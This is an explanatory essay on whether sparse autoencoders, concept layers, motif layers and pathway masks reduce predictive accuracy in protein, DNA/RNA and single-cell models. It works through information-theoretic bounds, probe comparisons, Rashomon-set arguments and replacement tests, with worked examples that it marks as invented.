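# Do sparse, readable features cost predictive accuracy in biological models?

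## What a sparse bottleneck is and how its cost is measured

Biologists use large neural networks to predict properties of proteins, stretches of DNA and RNA, and whole cells. The network represents each amino acid, base or gene as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. In these dense representations, most entries are non-zero and no single entry has a clear meaning. A sparse bottleneck is a layer or constraint that lets only a few features or connections carry information to the prediction. Designers add one so that people can read what passes through. For example, a feature might mark zinc-binding sites, or a connection might run from a gene to a process it takes part in. A feature is readable if a person can state its meaning in words that predict where it will be active on new inputs.

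Any such bottleneck can discard information that the prediction needs. Researchers who add one often say that it does not reduce performance, but they mean at least four different things by this.

### The models and what they predict

*Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) defines a protein language model as a neural network that estimates the probability of amino-acid sequences, much as a text model does for sentences. The network learns by filling in amino acids that have been hidden from a sequence. Work on sparse features often uses two families of these models, ESM-2 and ESMC. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2022, *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model*) scaled ESM-2 up to 15 billion parameters and used it to predict protein structures from sequence alone. Biohub (2026, *ESMC*),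 an American research non-profit, trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences. ESMC comes in three sizes, the largest with 6 billion parameters and 80 layers.

None of this training uses labels such as "stable" or "binds zinc". Researchers use labels later, in downstream prediction, when they take the trained network and fit a predictor to a much smaller set of measured examples. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, had 522 training sequences to predict the melting temperature of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments.

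DNA and RNA models take bases as input. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* mainly studies Evo 2, a language model of genomes. A typical downstream task for Evo 2 is labeling positions in human DNA, for instance as inside or outside a gene's coding region. Many RNA models are built for narrower tasks. When a cell splices an RNA transcript, it cuts out some segments and joins the rest, and which segments it cuts varies between tissues. Soma, a network from *Generative Design of Cell Type-Specific RNA Splicing Elements for Programmable Gene Regulation*, uses the sequence and the cell's gene activity to predict the share of transcripts that keep a given segment.

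Single-cell models take as input the activity levels of thousands of genes in one cell. The best known are Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* lists their usual applications, including annotation, which means identifying a cell's type from those activity levels.

### Four kinds of bottleneck

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers fit to a model whose training has already finished. It rewrites the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activations from those features. Let $x$ be the list of $d$ activations at one position in one layer, and let $n$ be the dictionary size. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, the encoder, the decoder and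 the loss are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder matrix gives each of the $n$ features a score. The TopK step, which Makhzani and Frey introduced in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving feature's column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ by its score and adds up the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Instead of using TopK, an older version sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert z \rVert_1$ to the loss, which favours fewer and smaller activations. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty also shrinks the activations of features that ought to stay active.

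The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 produces 1,280 numbers per amino acid, which *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* expands into a dictionary of 40,960 features. The most heavily studied of Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* has a dictionary of 16,384 features and a $k$ of 64, so more than 99.6% of the features are zero at each amino acid. Dictionary size also affects what the features mean. Biohub explains that one feature in a small dictionary may cover every metal-binding site, while a larger dictionary may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

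An SAE loses the difference $x - \hat{x}$, which its loss function measures only by size. The SAE can therefore drop a small component of $x$ with little increase in the loss, even if that component is decisive for predicting, say, melting temperature. A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the features are readable. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no useful structure. The SAE affects a prediction only if the prediction is computed from $z$ or $\hat{x}$; otherwise, the original model still uses its dense representation.

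A concept bottleneck is part of the model from the start. Its units must equal concepts that people named in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $x$ is now the raw input, $g$ maps it to estimates of the concepts, and $f$ maps those estimates to the answer. In one of their two applications $x$ is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and $y$ is the severity of arthritis. Their joint training scheme minimises, over the training examples,

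$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

so that $\lambda$ sets how much a wrong concept counts against a wrong final answer. All ten units may be active at once. The bottleneck is tight because there are only ten of them, and anything in the image that bears on severity but falls outside the ten findings should be lost. In practice some of it gets through, because a unit can carry more than its name covers (leakage). Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, built a protein language model with a layer for 718 concepts and, beside it, a second vector with no named meaning that also feeds the output. That second vector is a side channel: a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the readable features.

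Many proteins that control splicing attach to short RNA patterns called motifs, and a motif layer uses what biochemists know about this binding. The splicing model in *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts with two parallel components. One marks candidate splice sites from the core signals at the cut points, and the other estimates how strongly each of a set of RNA-binding proteins would attach at each position. The model then enforces sparsity on the binding estimates, and a final network combines the remaining estimates with the candidate sites to predict where splicing happens. This design has no dedicated unit for a regulatory protein whose motif is missing from the set, or for an effect of the way the RNA folds.

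A pathway mask restricts connections where the other designs restrict activations. The Gene Ontology is a curated catalogue of what genes do, arranged from specific functions to general ones. Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep GONet*, gave every hidden neuron one term from this catalogue and every hidden layer one level of it. For each layer a matrix $C$ holds a 1 where the catalogue links two terms and a 0 elsewhere. A strict mask would multiply the weights $W$ by $C$ entry by entry, and so delete every connection the catalogue lacks. Bourgeais and colleagues chose a softer version and add to the training loss the penalty

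$$\alpha \sum_l \lVert W^{(l)} \otimes (1 - C^{(l)}) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\otimes$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Unlisted connections remain possible but expensive. Their reason was practical. Of about 90 million connections in the full network, only about 48,000 appear in the catalogue, and a third of the measured probes have no annotation in it. A strict mask would have cut those probes off from the prediction however informative they were.

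*Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data* (Sidak, Schwarzerová and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that interpret a finished model from methods that change the model before training. SAEs belong to the first group, and concept layers, motif layers and pathway masks belong to the second. For a fair comparison, the obvious baseline for an SAE is the unmodified model it is applied to, but researchers have to build a baseline for the other designs.

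### Four comparisons behind "no loss of performance"

One way to test an SAE is to swap the activations $x$ at one layer of the original model for the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and record how much worse the output is. This measures the code's replacement fidelity. When Gao and colleagues put their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, into GPT-4, the model's loss on text rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Many papers instead report the loss recovered, a percentage measured against a model with the layer zeroed out. With proteins, the output can also be a structure, as in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies SAEs to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 that feeds the structure predictor ESMFold. A replacement test shows whether the code keeps the information the rest of the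 model uses, some of which may be irrelevant to the property a biologist wants to predict.

A different test ignores the rest of the model and fits a linear probe, which is a linear model on frozen activations or features. For a whole protein the usual recipe averages the vectors over all positions to get one vector $\bar{h}$ and predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot \bar{h} + b$. Ridge regression, the common choice, picks the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

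$$\min_{w,b} \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot \bar{h}_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

The researcher does this once with the dense activations and once with the sparse features, then compares the scores. The sparse probe has the added advantage that each weight belongs to a feature somebody may be able to name. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), probes of this kind on ESM-2 features identify known sequence determinants of a protein's heat stability and location in the cell.

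Murakami and colleagues base their claim that SAE features predict melting temperature "without loss of predictive accuracy" on a probe comparison. The dense vector $x$ has 320 entries and the sparse vector $z$ has 10,240. Since $z$ is computed from $x$, it cannot hold more information about the protein, but its encoder applies a non-linear step, so a linear probe may extract information from the longer vector that it could not extract from $x$. A sparse probe can therefore beat a dense probe even though the code has lost information. The test set is also small, with 147 sequences. The fine-tuned model's rank correlation with the measured temperatures (Spearman's, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is none) was 0.780, with a 95% interval from 0.689 to 0.849, so a loss of two or three hundredths would be hard to detect.

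A model trained with a bottleneck is best compared with a matched baseline that has the same data, size and tuning but no bottleneck. Koh and colleagues trained two controls, more than most studies do. Their "standard" model kept the narrow layer, with as many units as there were concepts, but was not trained to match those units to the concepts. The other control dropped the narrow layer as well. On the x-rays, the jointly trained concept model had a lower error than the standard model, 0.418 against 0.441. On the other task, naming the species in bird photographs, it misclassified 19.9% of images against the standard model's 17.5%. Removing the narrow layer from the standard model changed almost nothing on either task. Both controls were needed to establish that the higher error on birds came from requiring the units to match named attributes rather than from the narrow layer itself.

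For someone choosing a tool, the most important comparison is between the interpretable model and the best available black box. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the two models usually differ in many ways at once. Bourgeais and colleagues tested their interpretable model on distinguishing cancer samples from healthy ones. On one dataset it reached 92.5% accuracy, while an ordinary network with different layer sizes reached 95.1%. They describe the performance as similar, but the difference amounts to about 116 extra mistakes on their 4,462 test samples. They also trained their own architecture with the Gene Ontology penalty switched off, which is close to a matched baseline, and it averaged 94.5%. So roughly two of the 2.6 percentage points seem to come from the Gene Ontology constraint, and the rest from other differences between the networks.

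These comparisons can give conflicting results for the same system. Suppose a laboratory predicts the melting temperature of proteins and scores every model by rank correlation on the same test set. It adds an SAE at a middle layer of a large fine-tuned language model and also trains a small network with a concept layer. All the numbers below are invented.

| Comparison | With bottleneck | Comparator | Difference |
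|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with reconstructed activations, against the original | 0.66 | 0.78 | −0.12 |
| Probe on SAE features, against probe on dense activations of the same layer | 0.71 | 0.70 | +0.01 |
| Small network with concept layer, against its matched baseline | 0.64 | 0.63 | +0.01 |
| Small network with concept layer, against the best black box | 0.64 | 0.78 | −0.14 |

The laboratory could truthfully report that its SAE features lose no accuracy in the probe, even though replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction makes the model's predictions much worse. The probe needs only the features that track melting temperature, averaged over the protein, while the large model's later layers may depend on fine detail at particular positions that the reconstruction has blurred. The probe comparison also has a low baseline, because even the dense probe scores 0.08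 below the full model. The small network's concept layer does not reduce its accuracy, but the network is considerably less accurate than the large model for reasons unrelated to concepts.

With real data, too, better reconstruction can accompany a larger relative loss of predictive accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) fits SAEs to two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3. The reconstructions explained 89% to 94% of the variance in BiomedParse's activations but only 65% to 84% in DINOv3's. Yet when classifiers used the sparse codes, the best DINOv3 code kept 93.0% of its dense accuracy, compared with 90.2% for BiomedParse.

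### Two starting positions

Many people in the field think that accuracy and interpretability trade off. Bourgeais and colleagues call this the general opinion, and Hunklinger and Ferruz write of simpler, interpretable models that fall short of the accuracy modern applications demand. One reason to expect a trade-off is that a constraint shrinks the set of functions a model can compute, so the best remaining function can't be better than the original best and may well be worse.

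Others argue that people have mostly assumed the trade-off and seldom tested it. The best-known is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a problem often admits many models of nearly equal accuracy (a Rashomon set), some of them likely to be readable. Several papers on biological models report results consistent with this view. Ismail and colleagues conclude that interpretability "does not compromise performance" in their protein model. *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning* (Liao, Sudarshan and Regev, 2023) presents a splicing network that predicts accurately and explains its predictions. An earlier account of this work, *An "interpretable-by-design" neural network to decipher RNA splicing regulatory logic*, describes the network's accuracy as "on par" even though the design put interpretability first.

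The history of concept models gives some support to sceptics of the trade-off. Early versions were less accurate than neural networks trained end to end, and Koh and colleagues trace the perceived trade-off partly to that result. But the early versions were not end-to-end neural networks, so they differed in their whole method of learning as well as in their use of concepts. The comparison therefore could not show how much the concepts themselves reduced accuracy.

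## When a bottleneck must lose accuracy and when it can gain it

A predictor with unlimited labels and computing power could never do better on a sparse code than on the activations it was computed from. Real probes are usually linear and often trained on only a few hundred labels, and under those limits they can be more accurate on the sparse code. A bottleneck's effect on accuracy therefore depends on the label, the probe and the amount of data as well as on the bottleneck.

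### The limit that no probe can beat

Call the label $Y$, the activations $X$ and the code $Z = t(X)$, where $t$ is the encoder. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. By the data processing inequality, no computation on $X$ can raise it:

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The shortfall is exactly $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, the information about the label $Y$ that the activations $X$ still add once the code $Z$ is known. It is zero only when the code is sufficient for the label. Sufficiency depends on the label, so a code that discards half of the information in the activations may be sufficient for predicting zinc binding but nearly useless for predicting melting temperature.

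Losing information doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose a model correctly gives half of the proteins in a test set a 90% chance of being soluble and the other half a 70% chance, and a code merges the two groups. A probe on the code can only give every protein an 80% chance. Like the original model, it predicts "soluble" every time and is right 80% of the time. But its log loss rises slightly, from 0.675 to 0.722 bits per protein. Whether researchers find a loss in performance can therefore depend on which metric they report.

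The data processing inequality applies most directly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their code is a function of the same activations that serve as the baseline. A concept layer or a pathway-masked network starts from the raw input, as does the unconstrained network it is compared with. Both discard information, and the inequality doesn't determine which loses more of the information useful for the prediction. It also doesn't limit a model with a side channel that carries information around the bottleneck.

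### Why a linear probe can gain

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to separate information from usefulness. An encrypted message holds everything the plain text holds, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, yet an ordinary reader can predict nothing from it. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and measure how well the best member does:

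$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to $y$ given input $x$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the second line is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, the result is the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the label, so a linear probe's $R^2$ measures usable information.

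Processing data can increase this quantity. Decryption does this, and an SAE's encoder can too. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that the data processing inequality still holds, because a computed feature only makes existing information easier to use.

A small example in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how an encoder can make a linear probe more accurate without adding information. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. They share a single activation, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear probe on $h$ explains exactly half of the variance in $f_1$, however rare the features are, because $f_2$ also changes $h$. An encoder can split $h$ into $z_1 = \max(h, 0)$ and $z_2 = \max(-h, 0)$. Then $z_1$ equals $f_1$ except when both features are 1 and cancel in $h$. Using $z_1$ as the estimate of $f_1$ explains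 $1 - p/(1-p)$ of its variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$.

A small neural network trained on $h$ could learn the same split, so the advantage of sparse features should shrink when the dense baseline is a non-linear probe trained on enough labels.

So far the probe has been the best one in its family, which a researcher has to find from a limited number of labels. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with bounded weights, the margin of error on usable information shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Four times as many labels halve it. The same problem appears in the standard split of a fitted predictor's excess error:

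$$R(\hat{f}) - R^* = \underbrace{\big[R(f_{\mathcal{F}}) - R^*\big]}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\big[R(\hat{f}) - R(f_{\mathcal{F}})\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest error that any function of the original input can reach, $f_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the best predictor in the family $\mathcal{F}$, and $\hat{f}$ is the one fitted to the data. As Linzen (2022), in *Controling Complexity*, explains, a larger family can come closer to the ideal predictor but overfits more easily, and a smaller family does the reverse. A bottleneck improves accuracy when it lowers the sum of the two errors. It may save more estimation error than it adds in approximation error, or it may reduce the approximation error itself, as the split code does for a linear probe in the two-feature example. With unlimited labels there is no estimation error left to save, so the bottleneck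 can win only if the dense probe is too restricted to compute the code for itself.

### Capacity is rarely the problem

It's natural to suspect that 64 active features are too few to describe an amino acid's surroundings. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. With Biohub's dictionary of 16,384 features and $k = 64$, the choice of which features are active can carry up to

$$\log_2 \binom{16384}{64} \approx 64 \times 14 - \log_2(64!) \approx 896 - 296 = 600 \text{ bits}$$

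Identifying one feature out of 16,384 takes 14 bits. The subtraction removes the bits that would encode the order in which the features are listed, since that order carries no information. A code carries the full 600 bits only if every set of features is equally common.

Activation strengths add information, but counting it requires an assumption about precision. Shi and colleagues point out that a finite number of real-valued coordinates can in principle distinguish unlimited messages, so width alone does not limit capacity. If each strength has 16 distinguishable levels, the 64 strengths add 256 bits, for a total of 856. At the same precision, a dense vector of 1,280 numbers, the width of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, could carry 5,120 bits. The sparse code has about a sixth of that capacity, but a yes-or-no label needs only one bit, the identity of an amino acid needs 4.3, and a melting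 temperature to the nearest degree on a 64-degree scale needs six. If the code loses the label, it is usually because training used the capacity for other information.

Doubling the dictionary at fixed $k$ adds only 64 bits, whereas doubling $k$ to 128 raises the total for the choice of features to about 1,075 bits and also doubles the number of strengths. Reconstruction seems to follow a similar pattern. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that represent each pixel of the Earth's surface as a vector. With 16 active features, enlarging the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 changed the explained share of variance by less than 0.01. The dictionary's contents mattered far more than its size. The trained SAE left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, while a dictionary of 1,024 random directions left 22%.

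### Keeping 99% of the variance and losing the label

Suppose the activations vary along two independent Gaussian directions, $u$ with variance 99 and $v$ with variance 1, and the label is the sign of $v$. A probe on the dense activations can use $v$ to predict the label perfectly. The reconstruction $\hat{x} = (u, 0)$ keeps 99% of the variance but drops $v$, so a probe on it is right only half the time. If the label were the sign of $u$ instead, a probe on the same reconstruction would always be right.

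An SAE with $k = 1$ and a separate feature for each direction and sign hardly helps, because it keeps only whichever of $u$ and $v$ is larger in absolute value. That is $v$ for about 6% of inputs, so the best probe on the code is right about 53% of the time. With $k = 2$, the label is fully recoverable.

Variance figures from real models can mislead in a similar way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines language models in which a few unusually large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, which hides their errors in other directions. If $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share of the variance in other directions is roughly the reported unexplained share divided by $1 - w_1$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total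 variance left 33.0% of the variance in other directions unexplained. Subtracting the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut the error in other directions by 33.9% in that model, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the others tested. This correction stops one direction from dominating the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the SAE keeps the information needed to predict any particular label.

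The part of a signal that a model predicts poorly can have large effects. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) fitted simplified models to the voltage of a detailed simulated neuron. A two-layer model explained 96% of the variance but systematically missed spikelets, small voltage jumps that arrive from the cell's branches. Yet a decoder predicted the timing of the neuron's action potentials substantially better when the voltage included spikelets. A model can therefore explain most of the variance and still miss the part that drives behaviour, although these simplified models aren't sparse codes. Shi and colleagues describe a comparable case in a language model, where one component held 6% to 7% of the variance of the vectors that represented concepts. Swapping that component between two concepts brought the second into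 the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%.

### Few labels and many irrelevant features

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) bounds the number of training examples a learner needs when only $r$ of its $n$ inputs matter. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, a number proportional to $\log n$ times a polynomial in $r$ and the other quantities is enough. The result extends to linear least squares.

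Ng also proved a lower bound for rotation-invariant learners, whose predictions don't change when the training and test inputs are rotated together. These include logistic regression with an L2 penalty, most support vector machines and, under mild conditions on the starting weights, ordinary neural networks. Such a learner doesn't favor the original axes, so it can't exploit the label's dependence on just one of them. For any such learner, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether a single input exceeds a threshold, but the number of examples needed grows linearly with $n$.

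In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the error of L1 regression stayed low even with 1,000 inputs, while the error of L2 regression rose quickly towards 0.5, the level of guessing. L1 also did better with three relevant inputs, and when every input mattered but each had half the weight of the one before.

In a biological model, going from 1,280 dense activations to 16,384 sparse features multiplies the number of inputs, $n$, by 12.8 but $\log n$ by only 1.36. If a handful of features determine the property, the number of labels an L1 probe needs grows with $\log n$, so the larger dictionary requires few extra labels.

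This worked example compares the error from lost information with estimation error. The vector sizes, 320 dense activations and 10,240 sparse features, come from Murakami and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. Errors are in units of the noise variance. Ordinary least squares on $p$ dense activations with $m$ labels has an estimation error of $p/(m-p-1)$ for Gaussian inputs. For an L1 probe on $n$ sparse features, of which $r = 10$ are relevant, the estimation error is commonly approximated as $2r \ln(n)/m$. Suppose that a linear model on the dense activations can predict the labels perfectly, apart from noise, and that the information the SAE drops adds a constant 0.20 to the error.

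| Labels | Dense probe, excess error | Sparse probe, lost information + estimation | Sparse probe, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.79 | 0.20 + 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.20 + 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.20 + 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 + 0.02 | 0.22 |

The sparse probe is more accurate than the dense one with fewer than about 1,240 labels and less accurate with more, although the SAE discards the same information at every label count. Ridge regression would do better than ordinary least squares on the dense activations when labels are scarce, so in practice the dense probe would probably overtake the sparse one with fewer labels.

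Ng's logarithmic bound doesn't apply to ridge regression, the usual choice for protein probes, because ridge regression is rotation-invariant. If it predicts better from sparse features than from dense activations, the gain must come from something else, such as the encoder's non-linear step. Researchers can also use an L1 penalty on the dense activations, but this helps only if the property depends on a few individual activations, which it usually doesn't. Ng's lower bound describes a worst case, and a rotation-invariant probe can still do well if the relevant direction has a large variance.

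### The argument that simplicity need not cost accuracy

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman claimed that accurate models generally have to be complex, which he called the Occam dilemma. He also claimed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. These claims are in tension, and Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the dilemma disappears when the Rashomon effect is large.

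The argument starts from the premise that near-optimal models are plentiful. For a family $\mathcal{F}$, a measured loss $\hat{L}$, the best-fitting model $\hat{f}$ and a tolerance $\theta$, the Rashomon set is

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{set}}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loan-default dataset with 23 input variables. Boosted trees reached 72.3% accuracy, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, logistic regression 73.1% and a readable additive model 73.8%, each with an uncertainty of about two points. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

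Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute large sets of near-best models to randomness in the labels. Noise makes the measured loss more variable, which widens the gap between training and test performance. The analyst notices the gap in cross-validation and switches to a simpler family of models, in which a larger fraction are close to the best. They observed this larger fraction in simpler families across 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

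The remaining premise is that simple models lie close to complex ones. The main existence theorem in Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$, and that the loss changes smoothly between neighbouring models. If the Rashomon set has room for $B$ well-separated balls of the right radius, each ball contains a simple model, so at least $B$ simple models are also accurate. In a toy version of their argument, if 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. They acknowledge that nobody picks a simple family by random sampling.

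Together, these premises imply that an accurate simple model is likely to exist. This conclusion depends heavily on the closeness premise. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, moving to the nearest simple model raises the loss by at most $K\delta$, which guarantees a small increase only when $\delta$ is small.

### Where the argument is weaker for biology

Functions get harder to approximate as the number of inputs grows. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list an error bound that falls like $N^{-1/d}$ for approximations that are constant on each of $N$ pieces of a $d$-dimensional space. Halving that bound takes $2^d$ times as many pieces, which is a factor of 4 for two inputs, 1,024 for ten and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. A model that reads the raw sequence of a 100-amino-acid protein has at least a hundred inputs. Other simple families of functions may do much better, but there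 is no guarantee that any of them can closely approximate a good model of raw sequence.

Rudin similarly limits the claim to noisy problems with tabular data, in which each column already means something. Rudin contrasts these with images and language, where the input nearly always determines the label and large neural networks dominate. Sequence prediction resembles both. Assays give noisy labels, as in tabular problems, but a column that records "the amino acid at position 57" means little without its neighbours, much like a pixel. A pretrained protein model makes the data more like tabular data by turning the sequence into features that a simple probe can use. The argument then applies more plausibly to the probe, but the protein model remains as complex as before.

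Even where an accurate simple model exists, finding it may be impractical. Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe choosing the best subset of inputs as computationally intractable. According to the notes, L1 is the only norm-based penalty that both produces sparse solutions and keeps the optimisation convex.

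Rudin defends simple models by arguing that they can look inaccurate when the search for them is poor. In Rudin's view, Breiman found decision trees mediocre because the CART algorithm of 1984 builds them by rules of thumb, while modern methods can find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that one modern method, GOSDT, which searches for optimal sparse trees, needs up to a hundred times the computing time of ordinary trees. SAE training isn't guaranteed to find the best dictionary, so a poor result from one SAE is weak evidence that no good sparse code exists, though anyone who has to use that SAE still loses accuracy.

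*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easy way to judge whether searching for an accurate simple model is worthwhile, which is to run several different kinds of methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, on the same data. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large. If a large network is clearly more accurate, there is less reason to expect a simple model to match it.

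Evidence from pharmaceutical data suggests that transparent models lose little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical classification tasks. The main transparent model's accuracy was, on average, less than five percentage points below that of the best ensemble, a random forest. Whether that places the transparent model in the Rashomon set depends on $\theta$. A five-point loss may be acceptable for ranking candidates before a cheap assay but not for a diagnosis.

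### What experiments should find

Sparse features should be most likely to outperform dense activations when there are few labels, the probe uses an L1 penalty, and a few features determine the property. Their advantage should shrink as labels are added. They should eventually do worse than dense activations if losing information in the sparse code hurts accuracy more than making the remaining information easier for the probe to use helps it. Experiments that predict protein properties from small sets of labels can test for this reversal. Networks with restricted connections should show a similar pattern, and if their advantage comes from having fewer weights to estimate, random sparse connections should provide much of it.

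Raising $k$ should recover labels that depend on low-variance directions, as it does in the two-direction example. Enlarging the dictionary at a fixed $k$ should help less. If a sparse probe is still less accurate than the dense probe once the reconstruction is nearly perfect in every direction, lost information can't be the main reason, and the probe or its regularisation is a more likely cause. A higher $k$ may also make the features harder to read. Shi and colleagues cite work in which too few active features produced mixtures of correlated features and too many allowed degenerate mixtures.

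A sparse bottleneck should lose the most accuracy on properties with many weak causes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an idealised activation vector with one stable direction and random variation spread thinly over many others, and concludes that sparsity suppresses the spread-out variation. As a separate illustration, suppose a label is the sum of 1,000 independent Gaussian effects of equal variance, each with its own direction, and a code keeps only the strongest $k$ effects on each input. A linear probe on the code then explains about 33% of the label's variance at $k = 64$ and about 73% at $k = 256$. If the label instead depended on ten features that always ranked among the strongest 64, the probe would lose no accuracy at either value of $k$.

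Heat stability is closer to the first case, because small interactions all along the protein contribute to it, while a zinc-binding site is closer to the second. Averaging over positions should reduce the loss, because each amino acid can activate a different set of features. The small melting-temperature test by Murakami and colleagues is evidence against a large loss of accuracy for properties like heat stability, but not against a modest one.

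## Substituting sparse reconstructions inside protein models

A probe can predict well from sparse features even if the protein model could not. The replacement test checks the model directly by running its later layers on the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers don't retrain those layers, so the layers can't adjust to the information the SAE dropped.

### The change in cross-entropy and the loss recovered

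Suppose an SAE reads layer 18 of a 36-layer protein language model. A researcher hides some amino acids in a protein and runs the first 18 layers, which produce an activation vector $x$ at each position. The SAE reduces each vector to $k$ active features and rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. The researcher then replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at every position, and layers 19 to 36 compute the predictions from $\hat{x}$, without any information in $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

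The usual score is the cross-entropy over the set $M$ of hidden positions, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \ln p_i$$

Lower is better, and the unit is the nat. An even guess among the 20 amino acids scores $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats. Researchers summarise the damage in two ways:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

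$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss after the researcher sets the layer's activations to zero.

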